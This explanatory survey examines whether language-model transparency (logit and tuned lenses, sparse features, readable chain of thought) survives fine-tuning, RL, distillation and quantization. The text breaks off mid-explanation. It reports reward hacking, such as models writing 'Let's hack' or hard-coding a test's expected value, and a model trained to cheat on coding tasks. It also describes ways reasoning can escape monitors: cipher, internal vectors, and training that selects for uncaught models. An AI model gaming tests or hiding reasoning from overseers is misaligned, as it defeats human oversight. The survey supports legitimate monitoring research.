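# Which transparency properties of language models survive further training and compression

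## What can be read in a language model, and what later training can change

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, which produces a base model. They then train it further, on examples they have chosen or by rewarding good results, and often compress it so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Nobody writes down the rules the network follows, but base models are still partly readable. Researchers can use fairly simple tools to turn the numbers in a middle layer into words or split them into recognisable concepts, and anyone can read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

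A transparency property is a characteristic of a model that lets people read something about its computation. Most models that people use have had a great deal of training since they were base models, and very little of it was meant to make them readable. Whether a model's transparency properties survive this training depends a good deal on why the model had them in the first place.

### How a transformer reaches its prediction

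Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a long list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can take in information about the noun that "it" refers to. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts. After the last layer, a step called the unembedding gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The program converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one.

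What makes this machinery unusually open to inspection is the way the layers pass on their results. A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result on top. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running vector its usual name, the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own; it is the channel through which all the layers communicate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its state after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

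$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention part and the MLP part of layer $k$ added. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step at each layer, which changes the size of the contributions but mostly leaves the additive picture alone.)

Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by reading in a piece of information and adding its negative. Removing information this way would make sense because the stream has limited capacity. They estimate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

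### Four readable properties

The first property is that middle layers can be decoded into words. In a method called the logit lens, a researcher takes the stream at, say, layer 20 of 40, applies the final unembedding step early, and sees which tokens score highest at that depth. A transformer with no layers helps explain why this might work. Its starting vector goes straight to the unembedding, and Elhage and colleagues show that the best such a model can do is predict each token from the one before it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every larger transformer contains the same direct path, so the stream carries a rough prediction before any layer has run. Each layer then adds its correction to the same sum that the unembedding turns into scores.

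Pretraining scores only the final output, so that sum need not look more and more like the answer as it moves through the layers, though it would be natural if it did. Until the last few layers, a network could keep its intermediate results in directions that the unembedding ignores. Networks have some room to do this, because the starting vectors and the unembedding mostly use a small share of the stream's dimensions, leaving the rest free for other information.

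Sparse features make a model readable in a different way. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, usually one that researchers can label with a concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reproduce a "Byzantine Empire" feature that responds to English sentences about Constantinople and also to French and Spanish mentions of the eastern empire. Researchers find such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They expect a few entries to be enough because a single sentence involves very few of the vast number of concepts in a corpus.

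That same fact would let a network store more concepts than it has dimensions, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. The network would give each concept a direction almost at right angles to the others, and the concepts would seldom interfere because few are active at once. Barez and colleagues still call this a hypothesis because dictionary methods can recover interpretable features where there is no superposition, and neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts for other reasons. They also attribute superposition to "architectural permissiveness", meaning that the transformer's design allows it but doesn't require it.

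People can also read a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought (CoT), without any instrument. The model learned during pretraining to continue text written by people, so it works through problems in ordinary language, more or less as people do. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a "natural language prior" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

The fourth property is that the reasoning text is informative about what the model does next, which even clear prose might not be. Korbak and colleagues give two explanations for this property. The first is necessity. Within a single pass, information moves only upwards through the layers, so the depth of the network limits how many steps can build on one another. For a longer calculation, the model has to write intermediate results down as tokens and read them back in at the first layer, so the text serves as working memory. The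 second is propensity, meaning that models tend to think out loud even when they could manage without it. For example, models that exploited flaws in their tasks have written things like "Let's hack" before doing it. In a talk later the same year, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) added that models have trouble suppressing information in their reasoning even when instructed to do so.

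### What later training rewards and what it ignores

Fine-tuning is the mildest of the usual procedures. Developers continue training a pretrained model on chosen examples, such as customer-service dialogues or worked solutions, and the objective is normally to raise the probability of the tokens in those examples. Since the examples are text, the output stays text. The objective contains no term for the middle layers, so training will favor a rearrangement of the internals that lowers the error slightly, whether or not a lens or a dictionary can still decode the result. If the internals stay readable, it is mostly because the weights change little in a run that starts from the pretrained model and is short compared with pretraining.

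Outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL) removes more of the pressure to keep reasoning readable. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker marks the final answers, and training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely. Those tokens include the reasoning, but nobody grades it. Korbak and colleagues compare reasoning in this setting to the activations inside the network, which training shapes only through their contribution to a correct result. A mathematics checker doesn't reward reasoning for being in English, so a private abbreviation isn't penalised if the answer is right, and it may even help under a length limit. Earlier, when RL meant optimising for human preferences, almost all the pressure on a model came from text that people had produced or judged.

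In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs or internal states of another, the teacher. What the student inherits depends on what it is trained to match. A student trained to reproduce the teacher's written reasoning will pick up its style, whether or not that style is readable. If the student is trained only on final answers, distillation does nothing to keep its written reasoning readable. And unless the training objective includes the teacher's internal states, it doesn't push the student to represent concepts along the same directions, so a dictionary built for the teacher may be useless on the student even if the two models give similar answers.

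Unlike the other methods, quantization in its common form involves no further learning. It stores each weight with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so quantization rounds each weight to a nearby permitted value. Methods for choosing those values try to keep the model's outputs, or the outputs of its layers, close to what they were. Nothing in this process pushes the model to become less readable, but a rounding error too small to change the next word may still damage a faint direction that matters to a researcher.

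Commercial models usually go through several of these procedures, which makes it hard to tell which one caused which effect. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), whose title refers to supervised fine-tuning, uses a Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated a model's internal activity is. The coefficient rose by 0.035 between the base version of Google's small Gemma 2 model and the released instruction-following version. That rise is an order of magnitude smaller than the coefficient itself, and a light RL run on a model from another family did not change the coefficient. Someone who measured only a trained model would find strong concentration and might well credit it to RL, even though the base model already had it. The Gemma comparison also did not show which procedure caused the small rise, because the released version had gone through heavy fine-tuning,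 RL from human feedback and distillation.

### Structural and incidental properties

A structural property follows from the architecture or the requirements of the task, and it persists unless training directly rewards its loss. An incidental property results from the pretraining data or the starting conditions, and it persists only while there is no pressure against it. The distinction can be tested with a long training run that does not target the property. A structural property should survive the run, while an incidental one should weaken as the run gets longer if the objective even slightly favours the alternative.

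The additivity of the residual stream is structural because it is built into the architecture. It is less certain that sparse features are structural, or that the readability of the partial sums as words is. The pressure to represent many concepts in few dimensions comes from the task, so it should last as long as the model has to handle varied text. But which concepts get a direction, and where that direction points, seems to be an accident of the data and the starting weights.

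Korbak and colleagues describe an "externalized reasoning property" with two parts. The first is that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently hard tasks, and the second is that humans can understand the chain of thought by default. The first part is structural because it depends on how information can flow through the network. The second is incidental because working memory doesn't have to be in English, and the tokens would serve the model just as well if they took on meanings that no reader could recover. Even when the text is readable, the property guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears there, so any part that would reveal misbehavior could happen in the activations instead.

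Structural properties may not be permanent either. A developer can change the architecture, or a model can become able to do in a single pass what used to require written reasoning. Incidental properties may last for years if no one trains against them. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists both text-based reasoning and human-interpretable internal representations among the "contingent" properties that may not hold in future systems. The underlying report, Taylor (2026), *Loss of Oversight*, draws on interviews with 25 experts and describes more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. Expert judgement is useful for listing what might go wrong, but showing which properties have survived a given kind of training requires comparing models before and after it.

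### Three separate questions

Any such comparison raises three easily confused questions: whether the property persists, whether the instrument that researchers built for the earlier model can still read it, and whether the conclusions they drew with that instrument still hold.

In an extreme case, all of a model's structure can survive while a tool fitted to read it stops working. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire residual stream, together with every matrix connected to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The structure would still be there, but a dictionary fitted to the old coordinates would return nonsense. The logit lens would still work, because it uses the model's own unembedding, which would have rotated too. As far as anyone knows, fine-tuning does nothing so drastic, because it moves the weights in small steps from where they were. Still, a tool's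 failure to find structure after further training is only weak evidence that the structure is gone.

Further training can also make a conclusion about a model false without any obvious sign. Suppose a hospital uses a base model to draft notes, and its engineers have trained a sparse autoencoder on it. They find a feature that is active whenever a drug dose appears. When they switch it off, the model stops warning about overdoses, so they conclude that the warnings depend on this feature and set up an alarm that monitors it. The hospital then fine-tunes the model on discharge letters. A new autoencoder, trained from scratch on the fine-tuned model, separates its activations into features as cleanly as before, so that property has persisted. The old autoencoder still works well on ordinary notes but leaves larger errors on discharge letters. The conclusion about the warnings, however, is now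 false. The old feature still responds to doses, but switching it off no longer stops the warnings, because fine-tuning has built a second route to the same output. An engineer who checked only that the feature still responded to the word "milligrams" would miss this change.

The engineers could also have made the opposite mistake. If they had run only the old dictionary on the new letters, they might have reported that fine-tuning had made the model opaque, when the only thing lost was the old dictionary's fit to the model. Training a second dictionary would distinguish the two cases, but it takes money and computing time, so it is always tempting to skip.

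### The 2025 warning about reasoning text

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" (Korbak et al., July 2025) was the fullest early statement that one of these properties might not last. Its 41 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The position paper describes an opportunity for an automated monitor to read a model's reasoning and flag an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it, and gives four reasons for expecting to lose that opportunity.

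- Developers may scale up outcome-based RL until reasoning drifts away from legible language. The paper cites work from 2020 and 2022 in which language models drifted from readable English under outcome-based rewards.
- They may train on the reasoning directly, rewarding it for being short, say, or for containing nothing offensive. Such text may then reflect less faithfully how the model reaches its decisions.
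- Pressure can also arrive indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to look good may spill over. If developers use a monitor to find and repair flaws in their training environments, then over many runs they may end up selecting models that the monitor does not catch.
- New architectures may let a model reason at length in its internal vectors, with no need to put any of it into words.

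The first three concern what training rewards. The fourth would remove the structural reason for models to write out their reasoning, since a model with enough internal working memory would not need to. The paper allowed that supervising the reasoning might make models safer in other ways, and that a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in alignment. Its main request was that developers evaluate monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when deciding what to train or release, going back to an earlier version of a model if necessary.

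The paper offered little evidence that the reasoning models of its time were drifting. It argued mainly from incentives, supported by a few older experiments. Industry quickly took up the argument, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) repeats that technical and commercial pressures could end the opportunity to monitor models through their reasoning. Early measurements since then tend to support this concern. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the relevant properties in AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models and found many of them weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), co-written by Korbak, concludes from indirect measures that models will become harder to monitor through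 their reasoning as they grow more capable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers say OpenAI's Astra model reasons less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist was one of the original paper's 41 authors.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Much of the disagreement over whether reasoning text "still works" comes from using one word for three things.

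Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text. A model might start a physics problem in full sentences, then switch halfway through to strings like "v2 dn, sgn chk, alt no". Even if every step is correct and the strings are exactly what the model used to get its answer, legibility is low because a human reader can't follow them.

Faithfulness is how well a model's written reasoning reflects the computation that produced its answer. For example, a model might answer A to a multiple-choice question, but switch to C when an attached note says that a professor favours C. If its derivation of C never mentions the note, the derivation is unfaithful, even if it is perfectly legible.

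Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a specified property of a model's behaviour from what the model writes. Suppose a coding agent has to make a failing test pass. It writes a muddled and partly wrong account of the bug, then adds that it would be quicker to detect the test's input and return the expected value. This text may describe the underlying computation poorly, but it is enough for a monitor to predict whether the agent will cheat.

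Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to measure, because measuring it requires some independent knowledge of what happened inside the network. Partly for that reason, researchers have come to prefer monitorability, which *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) presents as a more concrete alternative, with legibility as one of its components. Usage of the term still varies. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes a system's actions and outputs in the evidence for a monitor, so a model could be monitorable in that wider sense even if its reasoning text revealed nothing.

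Each of these properties has its own test. To measure legibility, Korbak and colleagues suggest having a second language model grade the text for clarity. To find out whether the text plays a causal part in the answer, researchers can alter the text and see whether the answer changes. The direct way to measure monitorability is to let a model misbehave in a controlled setting and count how often the monitor catches it. A result from one test does not carry over to the others. For example, if the monitor is a language model that can read shorthand, RL could make the reasoning unreadable to humans without changing the monitor's score. Each score also applies only to a particular question. The coding agent's remark reveals that it cheated, but may not reveal whether it had recognised the task as a test of its honesty.

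## Reading a model's middle layers as words after fine-tuning

The logit lens decodes the residual stream's running sum before the final layer to show which word scores highest at that point. How well these partial sums read as words varies a good deal between models, even before fine-tuning.

### The logit lens

The method dates from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post about OpenAI's GPT-2 by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. Take a model with $L$ layers whose residual stream after layer $\ell$ is $h_\ell$. The model's final scores are

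$$\text{scores} = \text{Norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}(a_k + m_k)\Big]\,W_U$$

where the sum covers everything that the remaining attention and MLP parts will add. Norm is the model's last rescaling step, which brings the vector to a standard size, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens leaves out the sum, as though the remaining layers had nothing to add:

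$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

A logit is a score before the program converts it to a probability. The lens needs no training, so it works on any model with open weights.

On the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the lowest layers gave either nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, and the guesses improved in higher layers. Given the text "GPT-3, an aut", the lens first completed the last word as "autoreceptor" and then, in higher layers, as "autoregressive".

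The logit lens can show a calculation that never appears in the text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently evaluating 3² − 2. They then applied the logit lens to the layers at the fragment "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". In the lower layers, the output is noise. Further up, the top word is "nine", which is 3², and some layers later it is "seven", the answer. In the last few layers, the arithmetic disappears and the top token becomes "edly", which completes the word being copied.

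As nostalgebraist pointed out, each layer could rotate the whole vector before doing anything else. The model would compute exactly the same thing, but the lens would return gibberish. Two tendencies make this less likely, though neither rules it out. Each layer passes its input on unchanged by default, so the coordinates stay the same unless there is a reason to change them. Developers also usually train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

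### Models that the plain lens cannot read

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tried the logit lens on models released after GPT-2 and often got nothing useful. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open 32-layer model similar in design to GPT-2, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word in more than half the layers was often just the input token.

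To measure how far off the lens was, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p$ is the model's final distribution over tokens $v$, and $q$ is the distribution from the lens. If the model gives "red" and "blue" half the probability each, and the lens gives them a quarter and three quarters, the divergence is about 0.2 bits. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. When Belrose and colleagues averaged each distribution over a large body of text, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, because the lens favoured certain tokens whatever the text was about. By the same measure, the outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by 0.0068 bits.

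They traced the failure to two causes. The layers that the lens skips do not add zero on average, so leaving them out pushes every reading in the same direction. Also, a concept may lie along one direction at layer 10 and another at layer 25, while the unembedding fits only the arrangement at the top. Their tuned lens corrects both problems with a vector $b_\ell$ and a matrix $A_\ell$ for each layer:

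$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ is called a translator. To train it, they freeze the model, run ordinary text through it, and look for the values that bring the lens's distribution $q_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's own output $p$:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big]$$

The translator is trained to match the model's output rather than the correct next word, so training doesn't reward it for learning information the model lacks. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

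With translators, GPT-Neo-2.7B also gave sensible predictions below layer 21, so its middle layers already held much of what it was going to predict, in coordinates that the unembedding didn't fit. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) found a similar gap between the plain lens, which decoded the middle layers with roughly 5 to 8% accuracy, and a single learned linear lens, which reached 30 to 36%. Since GPT-2 and GPT-Neo have nearly the same architecture, whether a model is readable with the plain lens must depend on how its training run arranged the layers, not on its structure.

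The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, which is an odd goal for a tool meant to show what happens before the output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer. On a question whose answer is "red" and whose unstated intermediate step is "Mars", it showed "red" from 38% of the way up the network, and "Mars" appeared only among its lower-ranked predictions. In roughly the bottom third of the layers, the matrix $A_\ell$ changed almost nothing, and the whole advantage over the plain lens came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. At those depths, the tuned lens had learned which tokens are common and made little use of the text.

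Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, uses a matrix $J_\ell$ that records how a small change at layer $\ell$ would shift the final layer, at the same position and later ones, on average over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],\qquad t' \ge t$$

The readout then applies the model's usual final step to $J_\ell h_\ell$, so the logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably and the tuned lens least, but the order was reversed for predicting the output. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports an outside replication of the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, where both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens worked, the latter better. An attempt on the much older GPT-2 failed.

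Some of what a middle layer contains may not be readable as words with any such tool. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, directions that make a model carry out a particular task when added to the residual stream. The tuned lens helped most on a Mistral base model, where it raised the share of decoded tokens related to the correct output from 3.4% to 5.3%. On four of the six models, it made ordinary activations slightly less readable than the plain lens did.

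### Moving a lens from a base model to its chat version

The plain lens uses the model's current unembedding, but a tuned lens also has translators that were trained on the model before fine-tuning. To test whether these translators still work afterward, Belrose and colleagues used LLaMA 13B, a base model from Meta, and Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other developers had made by fine-tuning it. They trained one lens on each model, using text from RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data. Then they attached LLaMA's translators to Vicuna's unembedding and compared this lens with the one trained on Vicuna.

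On RedPajama text, the output of the lens borrowed from the base model was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than that of a lens trained on Vicuna. (Bits per byte is the divergence divided by the length of the text in bytes.) On conversations from Anthropic's Helpful Harmless dataset, the two lenses did not differ significantly. The borrowed lens also did much better than the plain lens. The paper concludes that fine-tuning barely affects the representations that a tuned lens uses, and that practitioners seldom need to train a new one.

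*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares the outputs of 66 fine-tuned models with those of their base models and finds a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte. The median is 0.95 for random pairs of models of the same type and 2.2 for pairs of different types. These figures come from other texts and compare whole models, so they give only a rough idea of scale. But they suggest that the loss of 0.3 bits per byte at the worst layer is not negligible, since it is nearly as large as the change that fine-tuning typically makes to a model's output.

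The borrowed lens did worse than Vicuna's own lens on web text but not on conversations, which is surprising because Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations. This is probably because Vicuna's own lens was trained on RedPajama and would have performed best on that kind of text, whereas neither lens had been trained on conversations.

The experiment shows that a lens can still work after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence that the model's intermediate steps survived, because the score measures only how well the lens predicts the model's output. If LLaMA's lower-layer translators made no use of their input, as was the case with Claude's, they would transfer almost perfectly as long as common words stayed common. The experiment also tested only one pair of models.

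### A model that reasons in cipher

Vicuna kept writing ordinary English. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) instead fine-tuned a model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so that "capital" becomes "pncvgny". They then looked for English inside the model.

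Their model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They collected its responses to prompts from real chatbot conversations, enciphered the reasoning with a mechanical rule, left the final answers in English, and fine-tuned the model on about 85,500 of the resulting examples. They used low-rank fine-tuning, which let each weight matrix change along only a few directions (here eight), and did not change the unembedding.

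They wrote or generated 50 test questions that take several steps to answer, such as which city is the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space. The model has to identify the person (Sally Ride), then the state where she was born (California), then its capital. It answered 72% of the questions correctly. Allowing for small spelling mistakes, the right person appeared in its enciphered reasoning in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%.

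An enciphered word usually takes several tokens to spell. Fang and Marks checked whether, partway through each word, the logit lens's top token was the word's English original. The match was poor at layer 40 of 80 and best around layer 58. They plot this as a curve but give no percentage for the peak. In a sample transcript for a question about the US president in 1905, layer 40 yields mostly word fragments such as "autiful" and "ahoma", with an occasional "Roosevelt". Layer 60 yields a stuttering but recognisable version of the reasoning, in which the model identifies Roosevelt as president, his birthplace, and Albany as the capital of New York.

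The concepts were present well before the layers where the logit lens could decode them as words. Fang and Marks recorded the model's activations on the plain words "Sally Ride" and looked for similar activations during the enciphered reasoning. The similarity rose near enciphered mentions of her name. Across such concepts, the signal was clearest around layer 20, where the logit lens would have revealed almost nothing.

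They then tried to recover whole passages without using the cipher or the original model. They took the lens's top token at every position and dropped repeats. A small Llama model turned the remaining tokens into paragraphs, and a larger one graded the paragraphs from 0 to 10 for similarity to the true reasoning. Layer 58 scored far above layer 40. Averaging the scores of layers 54 to 62 helped little, but discarding the lens's low-confidence tokens helped a good deal.

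The reconstructions read smoothly, which makes their mistakes easy to miss. In the Sally Ride example, the small model added a birth year, 1951, that appears nowhere in the reasoning. Another question was about the secretary of state in 2009. The enciphered text names Hillary Clinton, but the lens also produced the fragment "Cond", and the reconstruction begins with Condoleezza Rice serving under George W. Bush before it switches to Clinton. Rice did hold the office until January 2009, so the fragment could be a real candidate in the model's computation that it never wrote down, or it could be noise. The grader compares the reconstruction only with the written reasoning, so it would count the fragment as an error either way.

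Fang and Marks question whether a simple cipher like ROT-13 is a fair stand-in for reasoning that people can't read. They made the training text by enciphering English reasoning that the model had already produced, so the easiest way to learn the task was to keep computing in English and add a conversion step in the late layers. Low-rank fine-tuning favours the same solution. Every ROT-13 word also corresponds to exactly one English word, which might not be true of a private code that emerged during reinforcement learning.

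ROT-13 is also common on the internet, so the pretraining data surely included it. But the open models that Fang and Marks tried, including the full DeepSeek-R1, could not reason in ROT-13 when prompted to, so fine-tuning had to teach a new skill, though it didn't have to change the reasoning itself. The result resembles earlier findings on multilingual models, whose middle layers tend to stay close to the dominant language while the top layers produce another one. It is good evidence that training a model to write in a new form can leave the English in its middle layers intact, but it provides little evidence about training that changes what the model computes.

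### A model that reasons in vectors

A CODI (Continuous Chain-of-Thought via Self-Distillation) model reasons in vectors instead of text. Before writing an answer, it passes its final-layer vector through a small extra network and feeds the result back in as input, without turning it into a token. It does this six times, and the vectors it feeds back are its latent reasoning.

The model learns to do this through self-distillation. In one mode, it is trained to write out worked solutions in words, and in the other, to answer after six latent vectors. A further term in the objective penalises differences between the model's internal states in the two modes just before it answers, which pulls the wordless mode towards the verbal one.

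In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. In one of their problems, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, then each member recruits 2 additional people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. With the logit lens, 8 shows up strongly on the third latent vector and 16 on the fifth, while the other vectors give mostly low-probability tokens that are hard to interpret. The final answer, 24, doesn't appear on any of the vectors, which Cywinski and colleagues attribute to training on worked solutions that left out the last step. The pattern held across 1,000 prompts, including those the model got wrong.

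They also checked that the model uses these values. Accuracy didn't change when they replaced the third or fifth vector with an average from other problems with the same intermediate value, but it fell when the average came from problems with different values. When they changed the value stored on the fifth vector, the answer sometimes changed to the one the new value implied, far more often than with a random vector. The effect was limited because the prompt still implied the original answer, and the model can solve part of the problem from the prompt alone. On GSM8k, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the same model scored 36.7% when it answered immediately and 41.6% with latent reasoning.

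*Scratchpad Thinking* (Goyal, Peters and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in CODI, where even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps operate on them. This fits the other result if the count starts from zero, since the third and fifth vectors are then steps 2 and 4.

A series of small independent experiments then used tuned lenses on the same CODI model and team problem. These experiments also appear to number the vectors from zero.

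| Lens | What it recovered on the team problem |
|---|---|
| Plain logit lens | The intermediate values 8 and 16, and no final answer |
| Tuned lens trained on ordinary text tokens | "10" on vectors 1, 3 and 5 |
| Tuned lens trained on all the latent vectors | Mostly a copy of the final layer, with end-of-reasoning markers from vector 6 on |
| Tuned lens trained on vectors 2, 4 and 6 | Many more text fragments and line breaks |
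| Tuned lens trained on vectors 1, 3 and 5 | Only numbers, including "10" |
| Tuned lens trained on vectors 3 and 5 | No "10" |

The experimenter took 10 to be the final answer to the problem, but the correct answer is 24. Because 10 is the sum of the three numbers in the question and may have been the model's own wrong answer, this single prompt is poor evidence that a tuned lens finds the solution early. *Latent Reasoning Sprint #2* tested more problems and found that the final answer appeared most often on vectors 2 and 4, both as a tuned lens's first guess and among its first ten.

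Translators trained on ordinary text did better than those trained on the latent vectors. This surprised the experimenter, who took it as a sign that the latent vectors have stayed close to the geometry of text. Overfitting could also explain the result. A translator for this model has about four million adjustable numbers per layer, and each problem supplies only a handful of latent vectors, compared with perhaps a hundred text tokens, so translators trained on latent vectors could easily overfit. *Latent Reasoning Sprint #2* also confirms that these translators fail on the model's other activations, as either explanation would predict.

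Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, ran a larger study of CODI and an older method, Coconut, which starts with written reasoning and replaces it with latent vectors one step at a time. They built both kinds of model on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when the experimenters removed the latent reasoning, so it was not worth decoding. The models did need their latent vectors for arithmetic, and the study's main results come from those tasks.

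For each arithmetic problem the model answered correctly, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for a complete worked solution among the top ten tokens that each latent vector projects to. They found one in 65 to 93% of cases, depending on the model. As a control, they searched for solutions to five unrelated problems of the same length and found at least one only 2 to 8% of the time. When the model answered wrongly, they still found a correct solution in 24 to 36% of cases.

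The high figures depend on counting numbers from the question as already found. Without that allowance, the rate falls to between 8 and 17% for three of the four models, because their latent vectors contain the results of each step but not the numbers that went into it. The allowance seems reasonable, since a model doesn't need to copy numbers it can look up in the prompt. In a second test, Dilgren and Wiegreffe changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded steps changed to match. Coconut's rate of verified solutions dropped by up to 49 percentage points when they moved from GPT-2 Small to the larger Llama model, which is more worrying than the need for the allowance. CODI's rate hardly changed.

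All of these latent vectors are also easy cases for a lens. They come from the final layer, where the unembedding is normally applied, and the models that produced them had learned from worked solutions in text. Cywinski and colleagues and Dilgren and Wiegreffe both suspect that this training on text makes the vectors readable. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) applied the logit lens and other tools to CODI on step-by-step algorithmic tasks. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, they found the intermediate states only when the tasks had fewer than three steps.

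Huginn-3.5B is a more independent case. It runs the same block of layers repeatedly before producing each token, and it learned to do so in pretraining, without being trained to imitate a teacher that reasons in words. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked where final and intermediate results ranked in its lens readings on arithmetic problems and found only limited evidence of an interpretable chain of steps. This is what one would expect if latent reasoning is readable mainly when it has been modelled on text, though one model can't establish that rule.

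### Lenses before and after reinforcement learning

The remaining case, which worries people most, is a model trained purely by reinforcement learning (RL), with no verbal teacher. Cywinski and colleagues warn that such a model could develop representations that the logit lens reads badly. Nobody appears to have published the direct test, which would score a lens on the same model before and after RL. The "nine" and "seven" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that the plain lens can still read intermediate steps in a heavily trained commercial model, but there is no matching figure for its base model, so training may have made the lens work better or worse.

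The closest evidence comes from comparisons in which Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to models at different stages of training. In one, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. At the word "is", the lens gives "pain", "now" and "feels" on the base model. On the finished model it gives "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", before the user has asked a question. The lens produced sensible words on both models, but later training changed what they were about.

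Another comparison includes RL as a separate stage. The researchers took a model that other Anthropic staff had taught to cheat on programming tasks, first by fine-tuning it on documents describing such cheats and then by RL in coding environments. Safety training followed. On 40 ordinary coding requests, they counted how often words like "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the lens's top ten words. These words almost never appeared for a version of the model without any of this training. They were common after the fine-tuning on documents, more common after the coding RL, and somewhat less common after the safety training. The lens still returned coherent words after RL. But a count of deception-related words measures what the model was disposed to do, and it could rise even if the lens had become less accurate on everything else.

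## Sparse features in base models and their fine-tuned versions

A lens can only describe a layer in terms of the model's own vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from the activations themselves, so it can represent concepts that no single token names, such as a question about the model's feelings. But each dictionary is fitted to one model, so when developers fine-tune that model, researchers must either trust the old dictionary or train a new one.

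### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation $x$, usually the residual stream at one layer and one token, and rebuilds it from a few directions. The encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary, and the decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions. In a common version, the TopK SAE,

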